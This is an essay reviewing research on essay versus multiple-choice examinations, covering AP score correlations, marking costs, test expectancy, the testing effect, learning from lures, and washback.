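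Letting students choose questions also makes ordinary marks harder to compare. Suppose one student gets 6 out of 10 on an easy problem and another gets 6 out of 10 on a hard one. To adjust the marks fairly, examiners need to know how each student would have done on the problem they didn't choose, which examiners never observe. Choice also divides the candidates into many smaller groups. In a sample of 20,000 students who took the 2010 US history examination, Wang and colleagues found only 6,936 who had answered the same three essay questions.

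### Physics and English literature

The early analyses leaned heavily on chemistry and computer science. In those two subjects, Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993), in *How Unidimensional Are Tests Comprising Both Multiple-Choice and Free-Response Items?*, found that the written sections mostly measured the same proficiency as the multiple-choice ones. Wang and colleagues examined a wider range of subjects, using ten AP examinations from 2008 to 2010. The corrected correlations between formats were:

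| Examination | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Physics B | 0.96 |
| European history | 0.89 and 0.92 |
| World history | 0.89 and 0.91 |
| US history | 0.91 |
| English language | 0.81 (both years) |
| English literature | 0.77 and 0.78 |

The order makes sense, since listing the options changes a calculation much less than it changes the interpretation of a poem. The figures for European history are well above the 0.78 of the 1980s. More consistent essay marking should not, by itself, change a correlation that has been corrected for error, so either the examination had changed or at least one of the figures rests on poor estimates of reliability.

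Wang and colleagues then estimated how much these differences affect grades. They used a bi-factor model, which gives each student a general ability that affects every question, a second that affects only the multiple-choice questions, and a third that affects only the written ones. They simulated 10,000 students with this model, each taking a test of 55 multiple-choice questions and three written ones, so they knew the grade from 1 to 5 that each student deserved. They graded the simulated answers once with the bi-factor model and once with a model that assumed a single ability, and repeated the procedure 20 times for each examination.

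In physics, the single-ability model gave 76.7% of students the right grade and the bi-factor model 77.1%. In the 2010 English literature examination, the figures were 60.9% and 65.6%. Wang and colleagues called this difference, the largest, surprisingly small given how different the two kinds of question look. They also noted that the improvement would mean 13,950 more correct grades among 300,000 candidates.

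This result does not show what would happen if the College Board dropped the essays, although defenders and critics of essays can both quote it. Both grading methods used the students' written answers and differed only in whether the statistical model allowed for a separate writing ability. The comparison also favours the bi-factor model, since the simulated students came from that model. The error rates themselves may matter more than the difference between the methods. Even with the better model, about a third of the literature candidates got the wrong grade, because three essays and 55 multiple-choice questions leave that much error.

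Kennedy and Walstad, in *Combining Multiple-Choice and Constructed-Response Test Scores*, asked how many students in the AP economics examinations would get a different grade if more multiple-choice questions replaced the written section, which is a more useful question for an examining board. Hickson, Reed and Sander (2010), in *To Use Constructed-Response Assessments, or Not to Use Constructed-Response Assessments?*, studied the same question using 7,754 records from introductory economics courses at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. The lecturers had tried to write constructed-response questions that required a higher level of understanding. Hickson and colleagues regraded each format separately, giving the same proportion of students each grade.

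Hickson and colleagues show that switching to multiple-choice would have changed students' rankings about as much as setting another test. Only 28.5% of the students who earned an A+ on the written part of the mid-term test also earned one on the multiple-choice part. But students' written and multiple-choice grades on one test differed about as much as their grades in a single format differed between the mid-term and the final examination. Hickson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate real differences in ability from chance.

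### Essays and college grades

All the comparisons so far judge one part of an examination against another. AP grades are supposed to show who can do college work, so college records are a better test. Bridgeman and Lewis (1991), in *Sex Differences in the Relationship of Advanced Placement Essay and Multiple-Choice Scores*, matched AP scores with first-year grades at 32 colleges. In American history and biology, multiple-choice scores predicted a student's average grade across all subjects better than essay scores did, but the two predicted grades in history, English and biology courses about equally well.

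It is impressive that the essays predict course grades as well as the multiple-choice section does, given how unreliable essay scores are. Suppose that both sections correlate at 0.30 with course grades, and that their reliabilities are again 0.90 for multiple-choice and 0.50 for essays (all invented figures). Correcting for the error in the AP scores raises the correlations to 0.32 for multiple-choice and 0.42 for essays. The ability the essays measure must be more closely related to success in the course, or their extra error would have made them worse predictors. This is the best statistical evidence that AP essays measure something worth measuring, and it doesn't show up in an analysis of information or reliability alone.

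Bridgeman and Morgan (1994), in *Relationships Between Differential Performance on Multiple-Choice and Essay Sections of Selected AP Examinations*, compared students who scored in the top third on the essays and the bottom third on multiple-choice with students who did the reverse. The two groups did about equally well in college courses, especially where multiple-choice tests did not usually determine the grade. The students who were strong on multiple-choice also did relatively well on other multiple-choice tests, such as the verbal section of the SAT. If the essays only measured the same skills as the multiple-choice section less reliably, the group with high multiple-choice scores should have done clearly better in college. Bridgeman and Morgan caution that AP candidates are unusually able, so the result may not hold for other students.

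The format also affects who gets credit. In history, Bridgeman and Lewis found that men and women earned similar college grades and nearly equal AP essay scores, but men scored about half a standard deviation higher on multiple-choice. Examiners may have rewarded women for neat handwriting or fluent prose rather than history. *A Study of Gender and Performance on Advanced Placement History Examinations* (1991) reports that there was still no difference between the sexes when scorers marked the essays analytically for their historical content. Weighting the sections for reliability would widen the gap between men and women, but Bridgeman and Lewis concluded that giving the history essays more weight would reduce it without making the examination a worse predictor of course grades.

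The evidence that essays add something is also stronger for writing than for other subjects. Pearson and Garavaglia describe a 1980 study by Charles Werts and colleagues in which first-year college students wrote three 20-minute essays on different occasions and took a multiple-choice test of written English three times. The essays had something in common that the multiple-choice test did not share. Pearson and Garavaglia add that research in other subjects has often been poorly suited to detecting what written questions add, because some studies used only a few of them and others made them by removing the options from existing multiple-choice questions.

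They also quote the psychologist Richard Snow's remark that two tests may be equivalent for ranking students without being "psychologically equivalent". The ranking may be all that matters to a college awarding credit, but a teacher who wants to know why a student's argument failed needs to read the argument.

### What marking costs

The 300-fold difference in scoring costs can exaggerate the burden of scoring essays, because marking a multiple-choice answer costs almost nothing. The US government's National Assessment of Educational Progress tests samples of students and uses many constructed-response questions. According to the National Academies' *Item Scoring*, scoring its state-level reading and mathematics tests costs about $8 per student. That comes to $3.2 million for 400,000 students in an average year, or 1.8% of the programme's budget. Education Week's *Education Funding Report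 Roundup* (2014) gave estimates for scoring long essays on large state tests of $1.51 to $2.08 per student for people and 41 to 86 cents for machines.

Marking can account for most of the cost of an examination in a university course. Di Giusto (2026), in *Digital assessment formats in higher education*, itemised the costs of examinations at a Swiss business school. For 489 students, an electronic examination with open questions cost 28,922 Swiss francs, of which 24,500 paid for marking at half an hour per student. An electronic multiple-choice examination cost 4,422 francs. The cost per student was about 59 francs with open questions and 9 with multiple choice. In a class of 33, these figures rose to 94 and 42 francs because fewer students shared the cost of preparing the examination.

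Di Giusto also reports that going from paper to electronic multiple-choice cut costs by 85%, but assumes that marking each multiple-choice paper by hand takes half an hour, as long as marking open questions. Di Giusto also allows the same preparation time for both formats, one hour per task plus half an hour of review. Good distractors take time to write, so the real saving in a small class may be smaller.

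How much testing a reliable result requires depends on whether the test is meant to measure individual students or groups. A college needs a reliable score for each AP candidate, but a ministry comparing schools needs only a reliable average for each school, and much of the error in individual scores cancels out across a few hundred students. The ministry can also give different tasks to different students, so that a school's result doesn't depend on one or two topics. FairTest's *Costs, Values and Uses of Performance Assessment*, a campaign group's summary of a cost study, reports that for whole classes or schools, performance tasks and multiple-choice tests are almost equally reliable for a given amount of testing time.

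These costs and benefits leave out how students study in the months before the examination. Hickson and colleagues found little reason in the grades they analyzed to keep paying for written questions, but they hesitated to recommend dropping them. They were concerned that students might think an all-multiple-choice examination unfair and would study differently for it.

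## Students told which test to expect: how the format changes studying

Hickson and colleagues were concerned that students would study differently for an all-multiple-choice examination. Examination records can't show whether they would, because the candidates had all prepared for the format they took. To find out, researchers have to tell students to expect one format and then give some of them the other. Psychologists call the effect of the expected format "test expectancy".

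Suppose researchers ask a class to study a chapter, telling half the students to expect a multiple-choice test and the other half to expect an essay. Half of each group then takes the test it expected, and the rest take the other one. The table shows invented average scores for two possible outcomes.

| Told to expect | Better learning: multiple-choice test | Better learning: essay test | Better match: multiple-choice test | Better match: essay test |
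|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | 70 | 50 | 76 | 50 |
| Essay | 76 | 56 | 70 | 56 |

If expecting an essay makes students learn more, those who expect one will do better on both tests, here by 6 points. If students do better when the test matches how they studied, each group will do better on the test it prepared for. The essay scores are the same in both cases, so an experiment that gave everyone an essay would show an advantage for those who expected one, whether or not they had learned more. To find out whether they had, researchers need to give a multiple-choice test to students who prepared for an essay.

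An experiment may show both a general gain in learning and an effect of matching the test to what students expected. Suppose that expecting an essay raises essay scores by 10 points and lowers multiple-choice scores by 2. The average change, 4 points, is the gain in learning. The match adds 6 points to the essay score, and the mismatch takes 6 from the multiple-choice score. This calculation assumes that a point on one test is worth a point on the other, which is seldom true. But if each group outscores the other on the test it expected, matching must matter, however the tests are scaled.

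### Expecting an essay, in the laboratory and in class

Meyer's experiments, published in 1934 and 1936, compared what were then the old and new types of examination. Arnould (2017) reports in *test expectancy effect* that students who expected an essay did better on both kinds of test than students who expected multiple-choice. This pattern suggests that expecting an essay led students to learn the material better.

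Later memory experiments mostly compared recall, in which people produce the words they have studied, with recognition, in which they pick those words out from new ones. *Test Expectancy and Memory for Important Information* (Middlebrooks, Murayama and Castel, 2017) cites five such studies from 1976 to 1996 in which people who expected recall did better on both tests than those who expected recognition.

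One possible reason is that people think recognition tests are easy, even when experience should have taught them otherwise. In a 1996 experiment by Thiede, participants took a hard recognition test and an easier recall test, and still predicted higher scores when they expected recognition.

Students also say they study differently. In a 1933 study by Terry, they reported memorising separate details for tests on which they only had to recognise the answer, and drawing connections across chapters for essays. Middlebrooks and colleagues cite a 1971 study by Hakstian as contrary evidence. According to *Questions for Assessing Higher-Order Cognitive Skills*, Nolen and Haladyna found in 1990 that students expecting multiple-choice recorded facts and details in their notes, while those expecting an essay concentrated on main ideas.

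In 1991 Lundeberg and Fox published a meta-analysis, a statistical synthesis of earlier studies, to find out whether the laboratory results held in classrooms. The general advantage of expecting an essay test did not hold there. In many classroom studies, and in others with realistic material, getting the expected format mattered more than the format itself.

The laboratory tests may be too unlike school examinations. A participant who has to say whether "twig" was on a list can rely on a vague sense of having seen it. That sense helps much less when a student has to choose which of four events led the United States to declare war, at least if the wrong options are familiar too. Preparing for a good multiple-choice examination may therefore require much of the same studying as preparing for an essay.

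Experiments with textbook chapters fit the classroom pattern. Rivers's *How Test Expectancy Promotes Learning* describes a 2015 master's thesis by Colak in which college students read chapters of a psychology textbook, expecting either a multiple-choice or an essay test. They did better on the test they expected, both immediately and two weeks later. In *Test Expectancy Affects Metacomprehension Accuracy*, researchers randomly assigned 59 students to expect either memory or inference questions about a text, then gave everyone both kinds. Students scored higher on the kind they expected.

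Some of the benefit may come from expecting any test at all. McDaniel, Blischak and Challis (1994), in *The effects of test expectancy on processing and memory of prose*, considered whether readers pick out the important information whatever the format, to be ready for any test. They included a group who knew only that they had to learn the text. According to Rivers, readers who expected either a multiple-choice or an essay test did better than those who expected no particular test.

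### Word pairs and two kinds of recall

In experiments published in 2012, Finley and Benjamin found the better-match pattern even when both tests required students to produce the answer. Finley had first reported the experiments in a 2010 thesis, *Adaptive and qualitative changes in encoding strategy with experience*. Undergraduates studied lists of word pairs, such as *trumpet – planet*. Some then took a cued-recall test, in which they saw *trumpet* and had to supply *planet*. Others took a free-recall test, in which they wrote down as many of the second words as they could, in any order. Each student took the same kind of test on four lists. After a fifth list, some took that kind again and others took the other kind.

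On each test, the students who had expected it did better. Finley argues that a difference in effort alone can't explain this, because a group that worked harder because it expected a harder test should have done better on both.

The students' accounts explain the result. Those who expected cued recall linked the two words in each pair, for instance by picturing a trumpet blowing out small planets. Those who expected free recall concentrated on the second words, and some said they deliberately ignored the first. This saves effort if students only have to recall *planet*, but a student who has ignored *trumpet* gets little help when it appears as a cue.

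Students needed practice to adapt. In the two other experiments, they became better over successive lists at judging what they would remember and at dividing their study time to suit the test. Rivers concludes from later research that telling learners about a test helps, but that taking one changes their studying most. *Improving encoding strategies as a function of test knowledge and experience* (Storm, Hickman and Bjork, 2016) describes an earlier experiment of this sort. People read a passage in which they had to generate some of the words themselves, and saw from a fill-in-the-blank test that they remembered those words better. When they studied a second passage, they learned the words they only read as well as the ones they generated.

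Finley and Benjamin's experiments show that "constructed response" is too broad a category to predict how people will study. A history student who expects to fill in dates and one who expects to explain causes will both have to produce their answers, but they need to learn different things. Since the experiments used two kinds of constructed response, they can't show that recall is better preparation than recognition.

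### Which words are worth remembering

In most of these experiments, every item was worth the same. Middlebrooks and colleagues gave each word a value from 1 to 10 points to see whether the expected test affected what people chose to learn. In their first experiment, 48 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied eight lists of 20 words, each shown for three seconds. They earned a word's points by remembering it.

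Half the students expected and took a recall test after every list. The other half expected and took recognition tests on the first four lists. Each recognition test showed 40 words, and students picked the 20 they had studied. After the fifth list, this second group got a surprise recall test. The researchers then told them to expect recall tests on the remaining three lists, and gave them those tests.

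The recognition group had been getting 86% of the words right. On the surprise test they recalled 30%, compared with 42% for the students who expected recall. The difference was 0.70 standard deviations.

The two groups also remembered different words. The coefficients that Middlebrooks and colleagues report imply that a typical student who expected recall had about a 72% chance of recalling a ten-point word and a 14% chance of recalling a one-point word. For a student who expected recognition, the chances were about 24% and 32%, and the effect of value was too small to distinguish from zero. These students had studied sensibly for the test they expected, since someone who can recognise nearly every word has no reason to neglect the low-value ones. But their high recognition scores did not show how few of the high-value words they could recall.

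Once both groups expected recall tests, they recalled about the same number of words, but the group that had switched from recognition tests still paid less attention to the words' point values. Each extra point raised the odds of recall (the chance of recalling a word divided by the chance of forgetting it) by 8% in that group and by 38% in the group that had only had recall tests. Over the nine steps from one point to ten, the odds grew about 2-fold in the group that switched and about 18-fold in the recall-only group. Middlebrooks and colleagues report 24.5 for the recall-only group, but they count ten steps.

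Garcia Marques (2015) had predicted that people would adapt to the kind of distractors in a recognition test and do worse when these changed. In a second experiment, with 48 other students, Middlebrooks and colleagues made the recognition test harder by using distractors that were easy to confuse with the studied words. A student who had studied "shovel" also saw "shove" and "hovel", and the words now came one at a time. Recognition fell to 76%. On the surprise recall test, the gap was about as large as before: students who expected recognition recalled 30% of the words, against 43% for those who expected recall. But the students who expected recognition now slightly favoured the valuable words. Each extra point a word was worth raised their odds of recalling it by 9%, compared with 26% in the other group.

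Middlebrooks and colleagues concluded that an easy recognition test leaves people with study habits that are hard to change, and that a demanding recognition test has less of this effect. The evidence for the second conclusion is weak. They compared each group's first three expected recall tests, to allow for practice. In the first experiment, the former recognition group was significantly less attentive to value than the recall group had been. In the second, the difference was not significant. But the estimated differences were almost the same, at 0.09 and 0.07 on the model's scale. With 24 students in each group, chance may explain why only one was significant.

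Neither experiment included students who expected recall and got recognition, so the results don't show whether students who expected recall learned more or just studied in a way that suited the test they got. The surprise test was also the recognition group's first recall test. The recall group scored 38% on its first test in the first experiment and 34% in the second. Comparing the two groups' first recall tests reduces the gap in the second experiment from 13 points to 4, although the recognition group had also seen four earlier lists that it could confuse with the fifth.

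### A biology course with two kinds of examination

Stanger-Hall (2012), in *Multiple-Choice Exams*, made the comparison over a whole semester. In spring 2009, the University of Georgia offered two sections of an introductory biology course, with the same instructor, teaching, assignments and study advice. One section (282 students in the study) took only multiple-choice exams. The other (192 students) took exams that mixed multiple-choice and written questions. Students did not know the exam format when they signed up.

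Faculty Focus' *students studying and multiple choice questions* reports that the first section took four examinations with 50 multiple-choice questions each. Each of the second section's examinations had 30 multiple-choice questions and three or four short-answer questions. In both sections, 25% to 30% of the multiple-choice questions were "higher-level", meaning that they required thinking such as application or analysis, not just memory. Stanger-Hall told both sections this and gave them activities to practise that kind of thinking.

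The final examinations shared 90 multiple-choice questions, none of which had appeared earlier in the course. The last column of the table gives the difference in percentages as a number of questions.

| Shared questions | Multiple-choice section | Mixed section | Difference in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 higher-level | 59.54% | 64.40% | 1.4 |
| 61 lower-level | 66.46% | 68.76% | 1.4 |
| All 90 | 64.23% | 67.35% | 2.8 |

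The mixed section did better on multiple-choice questions although it had faced fewer of them during the semester (120 against 200). If only familiarity with the format mattered, it should have done worse. Faculty Focus quotes Stanger-Hall as attributing the difference mostly to the higher-level questions. The percentage gap was twice as large on those questions, but there were half as many of them as lower-level questions, so each kind accounted for half of the extra correct answers. The gain was small and less confined to critical thinking than the quotation implies.

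Both sections also answered the same essay question, and the mixed section did better on that too. This is weaker evidence, because the essay was a normal part of the mixed section's exam but only extra credit for the other students, who may not have tried as hard.

Both sections reported studying around three to three and a half hours a week, about half of what Stanger-Hall recommended. They also reported about the same number of passive study methods, such as highlighting the textbook or rewriting notes. The mixed section reported more active methods, such as writing their own questions or closing their notes and testing how much they remembered, in three of the four surveys, and the number rose as the semester went on. The multiple-choice section also reported more active methods after its examinations, but the increase was smaller.

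Students in the mixed section rated the fairness of grading much lower than students in the other section did, even though more of them said they saw the value of learning at all levels (72.1%, against 57.3%). They were probably dissatisfied partly because the other section of the same course had an examination that looked easier. Stanger-Hall adds that written answers made mistakes in reasoning more obvious. Students in both sections objected to the emphasis on higher-level thinking, and one wrote that the instructor should "just teach biology". Stanger-Hall recommends that all introductory science classes use a mixed format, so that students cannot complain that another class has an easier one.

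The main weakness of the study is that Stanger-Hall did not assign students to sections at random. Students didn't know the test format when they chose a section, but they could choose one to suit their timetable or to be with friends. The difference on the final examination remained after Stanger-Hall adjusted for grade point average and gender. However, the 474 students were in only two classes, so other differences between the classes, such as their size or hour of the day, could still be responsible.

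The study also does not isolate the effect of expecting written questions. Students in the mixed section both prepared for these questions and answered them, and taking a test can itself teach. In the abstract, Stanger-Hall reports a correlation and interprets it as suggesting that exams with only multiple-choice questions hinder critical thinking, but two classes are too few to establish that.

### The format or the difficulty of the questions

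Written questions usually also require more thought, so the level of the questions could explain results like Stanger-Hall's. In *Teaching to the Test…or Testing to Teach*, Jensen, McDaniel and colleagues (2014) varied the level directly. They taught two sections of an introductory biology course in the same inquiry-based style. One section's quizzes and examinations mainly tested memory, while the other's required students to apply, analyse and evaluate. Rivers reports that the second section did better on the high-level questions in a final examination that included both kinds. A teacher might therefore get some of the benefit of essays from higher-level multiple-choice questions.

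*The Greatest Learning Return on Your Pedagogical Investment* compared a range of biology classes and found no greater gains in higher-order skills in those with higher-level examinations. The paper gives four possible explanations for the conflict with earlier work. One is that it counted only high-stakes examinations, which give students little feedback to improve with. Another is that most of the instructors set low-level questions, so there were few demanding examinations to compare.

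The evidence that students adapt to the test they expect is stronger than the evidence that expecting an essay makes them learn more. Adaptation has been found with word lists, textbook chapters and two kinds of recall, and it grows as students gain experience with the test. The learning benefit is well supported for recall in the laboratory, but the classroom evidence comes from a few courses whose teachers also knew the format and may have adapted their lessons to it. A school that sets multiple-choice tests all year and adds one essay at the end should not expect the essay to change much, because its students will have spent the year learning to study for multiple choice.

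## Practising on multiple-choice questions: what is learned and what errors remain

Stanger-Hall's mixed section may have benefited simply from answering written questions all semester, because answering questions about material improves later memory of it more than rereading does. Psychologists call this the testing effect.

Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had students read prose passages and then either reread them or write down everything they could remember, without feedback. Five minutes later, students remembered more of the passages they had reread, but after two days or a week they remembered more of those they had practised recalling. The effect also appears in ordinary courses. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Testing (Quizzing) Boosts Classroom Learning*, combined 222 classroom studies covering 48,478 students and found that quizzes raised achievement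 by an average of 0.50 standard deviations.

A student who takes a four-option multiple-choice quiz reads three wrong answers for every right one, and may learn some of the wrong ones too. When students instead write down what they remember, the only wrong answers they see are their own.

### Right answers and lures

Roediger and Marsh (2005), in *The positive and negative consequences of multiple-choice testing*, measured both kinds of learning in one experiment. Students read 18 short passages on subjects such as science, geography and famous people. They then took a multiple-choice test on those passages and on 18 others they had not read. Each question had two, four or six options, so students saw one, three or five distractors, which memory researchers call lures.

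Finally, the students answered the same questions without any options, along with questions that had not been on the multiple-choice test. The instructions warned them not to guess and to give only answers they were sure of. Roediger and Karpicke's review *The Power of Testing Memory* (2006) gives the results as percentages of the final questions:

| Final answer | Not practised | Practised with 2 options | With 4 options | With 6 options |
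|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, passage read | 40 | 67 | 61 | 61 |
| Correct, passage not read | 16 | 34 | 28 | 26 |
| Lure, passage read | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Lure, passage not read | 6 | 9 | 13 | 15 |

Practising on multiple-choice questions clearly helped students answer questions without options, even about passages they had never seen. But students who had practised also gave more lures (wrong options) as answers, and the more lures they had read, the more they gave.

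How much students learn relative to the errors they pick up depends heavily on whether they had studied. For passages they had read, practising on six-option questions raised correct answers by 21 percentage points and lures (wrong options given as answers) by 5. For passages they had not read, it raised correct answers by 10 points and lures by 9. Ordinary examinations may do more harm than this practice did, because few penalise guessing.

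Fazio, Agarwal and colleagues found, in *Memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing on immediate and delayed tests*, that a week's delay reduced both the gain and the harm from multiple-choice testing but removed neither. Marsh, Agarwal and Roediger used retired admissions-test questions in biology, chemistry and history for *Memorial Consequences of Answering SAT II Questions*. Students who scored well on the multiple-choice questions benefited from answering them. Weaker undergraduates benefited less, and weaker high-school students ended up worse off.

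### How a wrong option comes to seem true

One possible cause is familiarity. In a 1977 experiment by Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, people rated statements they had read repeatedly as more likely to be true than new ones, whether the statements were true or false. Toppino later found the same effect with distractors from multiple-choice tests. If familiarity were the main cause, students could come to believe any distractor they read, even one they had rejected.

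In *The memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing*, Marsh, Roediger and colleagues (2007) instead attribute the errors mainly to faulty reasoning. A student who answers the question about 1917 by choosing the German invasion of Belgium has probably found a reason for the choice, such as that the United States wanted to defend a small neutral country. Having worked this out and had no correction, the student now believes it, so a warning not to guess won't stop them from giving the same answer later.

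This explanation fits the results of *When additional multiple-choice lures aid versus hinder later memory*, by Butler, Marsh and colleagues, in which extra lures improved later recall of word lists but harmed recall of facts from prose. The difference seems to depend on how often students chose correctly. Comparing the right answer with more lures strengthened their memory of it when the test was easy enough that they nearly always chose it, but when they made many mistakes, the extra lures led them to remember more wrong answers.

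Feedback corrects many of the errors that students learn from multiple-choice questions. Butler and Roediger (2008), in *Feedback enhances the positive effects and reduces the negative effects*, gave students a multiple-choice test on passages they had studied, with immediate feedback, delayed feedback or none. On a later test without options, both groups that got feedback gave more correct answers than the group that got none, and fewer of the wrong options from the first test. But teachers often withhold feedback because marking takes time in large classes or because they want to reuse the questions and so keep them secret.

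Written tests need feedback too, since people who recall something false on one test tend to repeat it on the next. They need fuller feedback than multiple-choice tests because a student told only that a written answer is wrong could replace it with almost anything, whereas a four-option question leaves only three other answers to consider.

### Practising by choosing or by writing

Two meta-analyses disagree about which format makes better practice. Rowland (2014), in *The effect of testing versus restudy on retention*, found larger benefits from recall than from recognition. Adesope, Trevisan and Sundararajan (2017), in *Rethinking the Use of Tests*, got a higher estimate for multiple-choice than for any kind of recall. Yang and colleagues quote these estimates, in standard deviations:

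| Practice format | Rowland | Adesope and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Cued recall | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Short answer | – | 0.48 |
| Multiple-choice | 0.36 (with other recognition tests) | 0.70 |

Part of the conflict may arise because Rowland's figure for recognition covers word-list tests as well as multiple-choice questions. The figures in the table may also come from a subset of Rowland's comparisons, since the average over all of them was only 0.50.

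The comparison groups differ as well. Rowland compared testing only with restudying. Adesope and colleagues also included studies whose comparison group did nothing more with the material. The benefit of testing was 0.93 in those studies, against 0.51 when the comparison group restudied. If half of the multiple-choice studies and none of the short-answer studies used a comparison group that did nothing more, the two formats would average 0.72 and 0.51 even if they were equally effective. That gap is about as large as the one in the table. Comparing averages from different studies therefore can't show which format works better in either meta-analysis.

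Experiments that put the same questions in both formats are more informative, though Karpicke (2025), reviewing them, calls the picture "decidedly murky". Taking feedback into account makes much of it clearer. In *Test format and corrective feedback modify the effect of testing* (Kang, McDermott and Roediger, 2007), students read articles, practised in one format and took a final test three days later. In the first experiment, without feedback, students got 86% of the multiple-choice practice questions right but only 54% of the short-answer ones, and multiple-choice practice led to better final scores. In the second, students saw the correct answers after practising, and short-answer practice led to better final scores. Each result held whether the final test was multiple-choice or short-answer.

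Recalling an answer therefore seems to teach more than choosing it, but only if students succeed or learn the answer afterwards. *Examining the Testing Effect in University Teaching* (Greving and Richter, 2018) similarly found that, in a university course, short-answer practice helped with content students could retrieve, while multiple-choice practice had no detectable benefit. *Testing the testing effect in the classroom* (McDaniel and colleagues, 2007) found that, in an online college course with feedback, short-answer quizzes helped more than multiple-choice quizzes, even though the exams were multiple-choice.

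Smith and Karpicke (2014) also tried a hybrid format, in which students first wrote an answer and then chose one from a list. A week later, students who had practised in any format did better than those who had only read the texts. Short-answer and hybrid practice had little or no advantage over multiple-choice practice until the fourth experiment, in which the researchers made the answers easier to recall during practice.

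*The battle of question formats* (van Wijk, de Jonge and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at Leiden University Medical Center in which students practised without feedback and did not have a high success rate. The 45 students were taking an optional course on lifestyle and health. After each of four evening classes, they answered eight questions, half of them multiple-choice and half requiring an answer of no more than four words. The format of each question was assigned at random for each student. Three to six weeks later, the students answered the questions again, half in the format they had practised and half in the other.

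In a study by Van Wijk and colleagues, students got 57% of the questions right if they had practised them as multiple-choice and 51% if they had practised them as very short answers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had expected very short answers to be better practice, but multiple-choice practice was slightly ahead even on final questions without options, at about 50% against 45%.

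The likely reason is that students had got 74% of the multiple-choice practice questions right but only 59% of the others. In both formats, students who had answered a question correctly in practice got it right again about 68% of the time. Some of the correct multiple-choice answers must have been lucky guesses, so this comparison is rough. The trial also can't show how much students learned from either format, because it had no unpractised questions.

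### Distractors that are worth ruling out

Little, Bjork and colleagues (2012) argued in *Multiple-Choice Tests Exonerated, at Least of Some Charges* that well-chosen distractors can make students recall much more when answering multiple-choice questions, because they have to remember why each distractor is wrong. The case for recall tests assumes instead that students answer these questions by recognising the right option.

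Their questions came in pairs with the same options. In one pair, the first question asked for the tallest geyser in Yellowstone National Park (Steamboat Geyser) and the second for the oldest (Castle Geyser), and both listed these two along with Old Faithful and Daisy Geyser. A student who has read about the park might reject Castle Geyser as the tallest by remembering that it is the oldest, and so practise recalling the answer to the second question before it is asked.

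In the first experiment, 32 undergraduates read passages about Yellowstone and Saturn. The questions came in related pairs, and students practised on one passage by answering one question from each pair, either with answer options (multiple-choice) or without (short-answer). Five minutes later they answered every question without options. Multiple-choice practice improved their answers to the practised questions more than short-answer practice did. On the unpractised question in each pair, students who had practised without options did worse than on questions about the passage they had not practised. Recalling one fact can make competing facts harder to recall, but multiple-choice practice did not have this effect.

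The second experiment added feedback for half of its 96 students. The two formats then led to about equally good recall of the practised answers, but multiple-choice practice still led to better answers on the related questions.

Students had seen the answers to the related questions printed as options, but an earlier experiment by Little and Elizabeth Bjork suggests that seeing them was not enough to improve later recall. In that experiment, students had to say which outer planet astronomers had discovered through mathematical prediction (Neptune). They later recalled facts about the wrong options better if these had been Uranus and Saturn, but not if they had been Mercury and Mars, which students could dismiss as inner planets without recalling anything else about them.

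The conditions were favourable because students had just read the passages and were encouraged to use all of the 20-plus seconds they had for each question. Little and Bjork later found that the benefits lasted 48 hours, but a school needs them to last for months. Plausible distractors are also the ones a badly prepared student is most likely to choose and remember, so the same list of geysers could teach two facts to one student and two errors to another.

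More recently, researchers have looked for ways to make students consider the options properly. Little and Bjork (2026), in *A Special Issue Introduction*, describe an experiment in which students indicated how strongly they leaned towards each option. This improved their later answers to related questions more than ordinary multiple-choice practice did. They also report a finding from *The Role of Answer Justification in Multiple-Choice Testing* (2025) that students learned more when they had to justify their choices. The number of options may matter too. In *Supporting comprehension* (2025), students who practised on multiple-choice questions scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a later short-answer comprehension test than those who practised on true-or-false questions.

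### Using the knowledge without the options

Psychologists use the term "transfer" for applying what was learned to a new situation. Pan and Rickard (2018), in *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning*, combined 122 experiments with 10,382 participants that compared practice tests with rereading or similar activities. The average benefit of practice tests on questions that differed from the practice questions was 0.40 standard deviations. Transfer was among the strongest when only the format changed, and was also strong for questions that asked students to apply what they had learned or draw inferences from it. It was weakest for material that students had read but not practised, for problems involving worked examples, and for questions that swapped the cue and the answer.

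A student who has practised the multiple-choice question about 1917 and learned that the answer is unrestricted submarine warfare should be able to name that policy later without seeing any options. The practice is less likely to help with the reverse question, which asks what the United States did when Germany resumed the policy, or with a question about the Zimmermann telegram, which was in the chapter but not in the quiz.

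Pan and Rickard found that transfer depended strongly on three conditions: the new question required the same answer, students had done well in practice, and the practice was elaborated, for instance with explanations of the answers. When they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they often estimated no transfer where these conditions were absent.

Multiple-choice practice is therefore most likely to build knowledge that students can use without options if they have already studied enough to answer most of the questions correctly. They also need distractors they can rule out only by remembering something about them, enough time to do so, and the correct answer afterwards. Students should practise retrieving what the later question will ask for. If they will have to explain why the United States entered the war, they should practise explaining it, for example by writing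 a sentence in support of option B before finding out whether it is right.

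## A navy gunnery school changes its test, and the dispute over judging tests by their effects

In a school, the teacher usually decides what students practise. If grades depend on a test, teachers have a reason to plan their lessons around it. Researchers use the term "washback" for the effect of a test on teaching and studying.

In the 1984 journal version of *The Real Test Bias*, Norman Frederiksen, one of the psychologists behind the Formulating Hypotheses test, described a US Navy school that trained gunner's mates, the sailors who maintain a ship's guns, during the Second World War. The school graded them with written tests based on the manuals. When tests on real guns replaced the written ones, teaching moved to practice on guns, and different aptitude tests began to predict the students' grades.

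Under the written tests, an hour with the manual probably raised a student's grade more than an hour spent taking a gun apart. The new tests reversed this, so an instructor who wanted the class to pass would have changed the lessons without being ordered to.

The armed forces used aptitude tests to decide which recruits to train for which job, and psychologists judged the tests by how well they predicted later performance. If grades come from written tests on a manual, a reading test will probably predict them well, and the navy will fill its gunnery schools with good readers. A test of mechanical skill should be the better predictor if grades come from work on guns. A correlation with grades is therefore poor evidence for an aptitude test if the grades measure the wrong thing. Shepard (1993), in *Evaluating Test Validity*, notes that some experts had recognised this "criterion problem" by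 about 1950.

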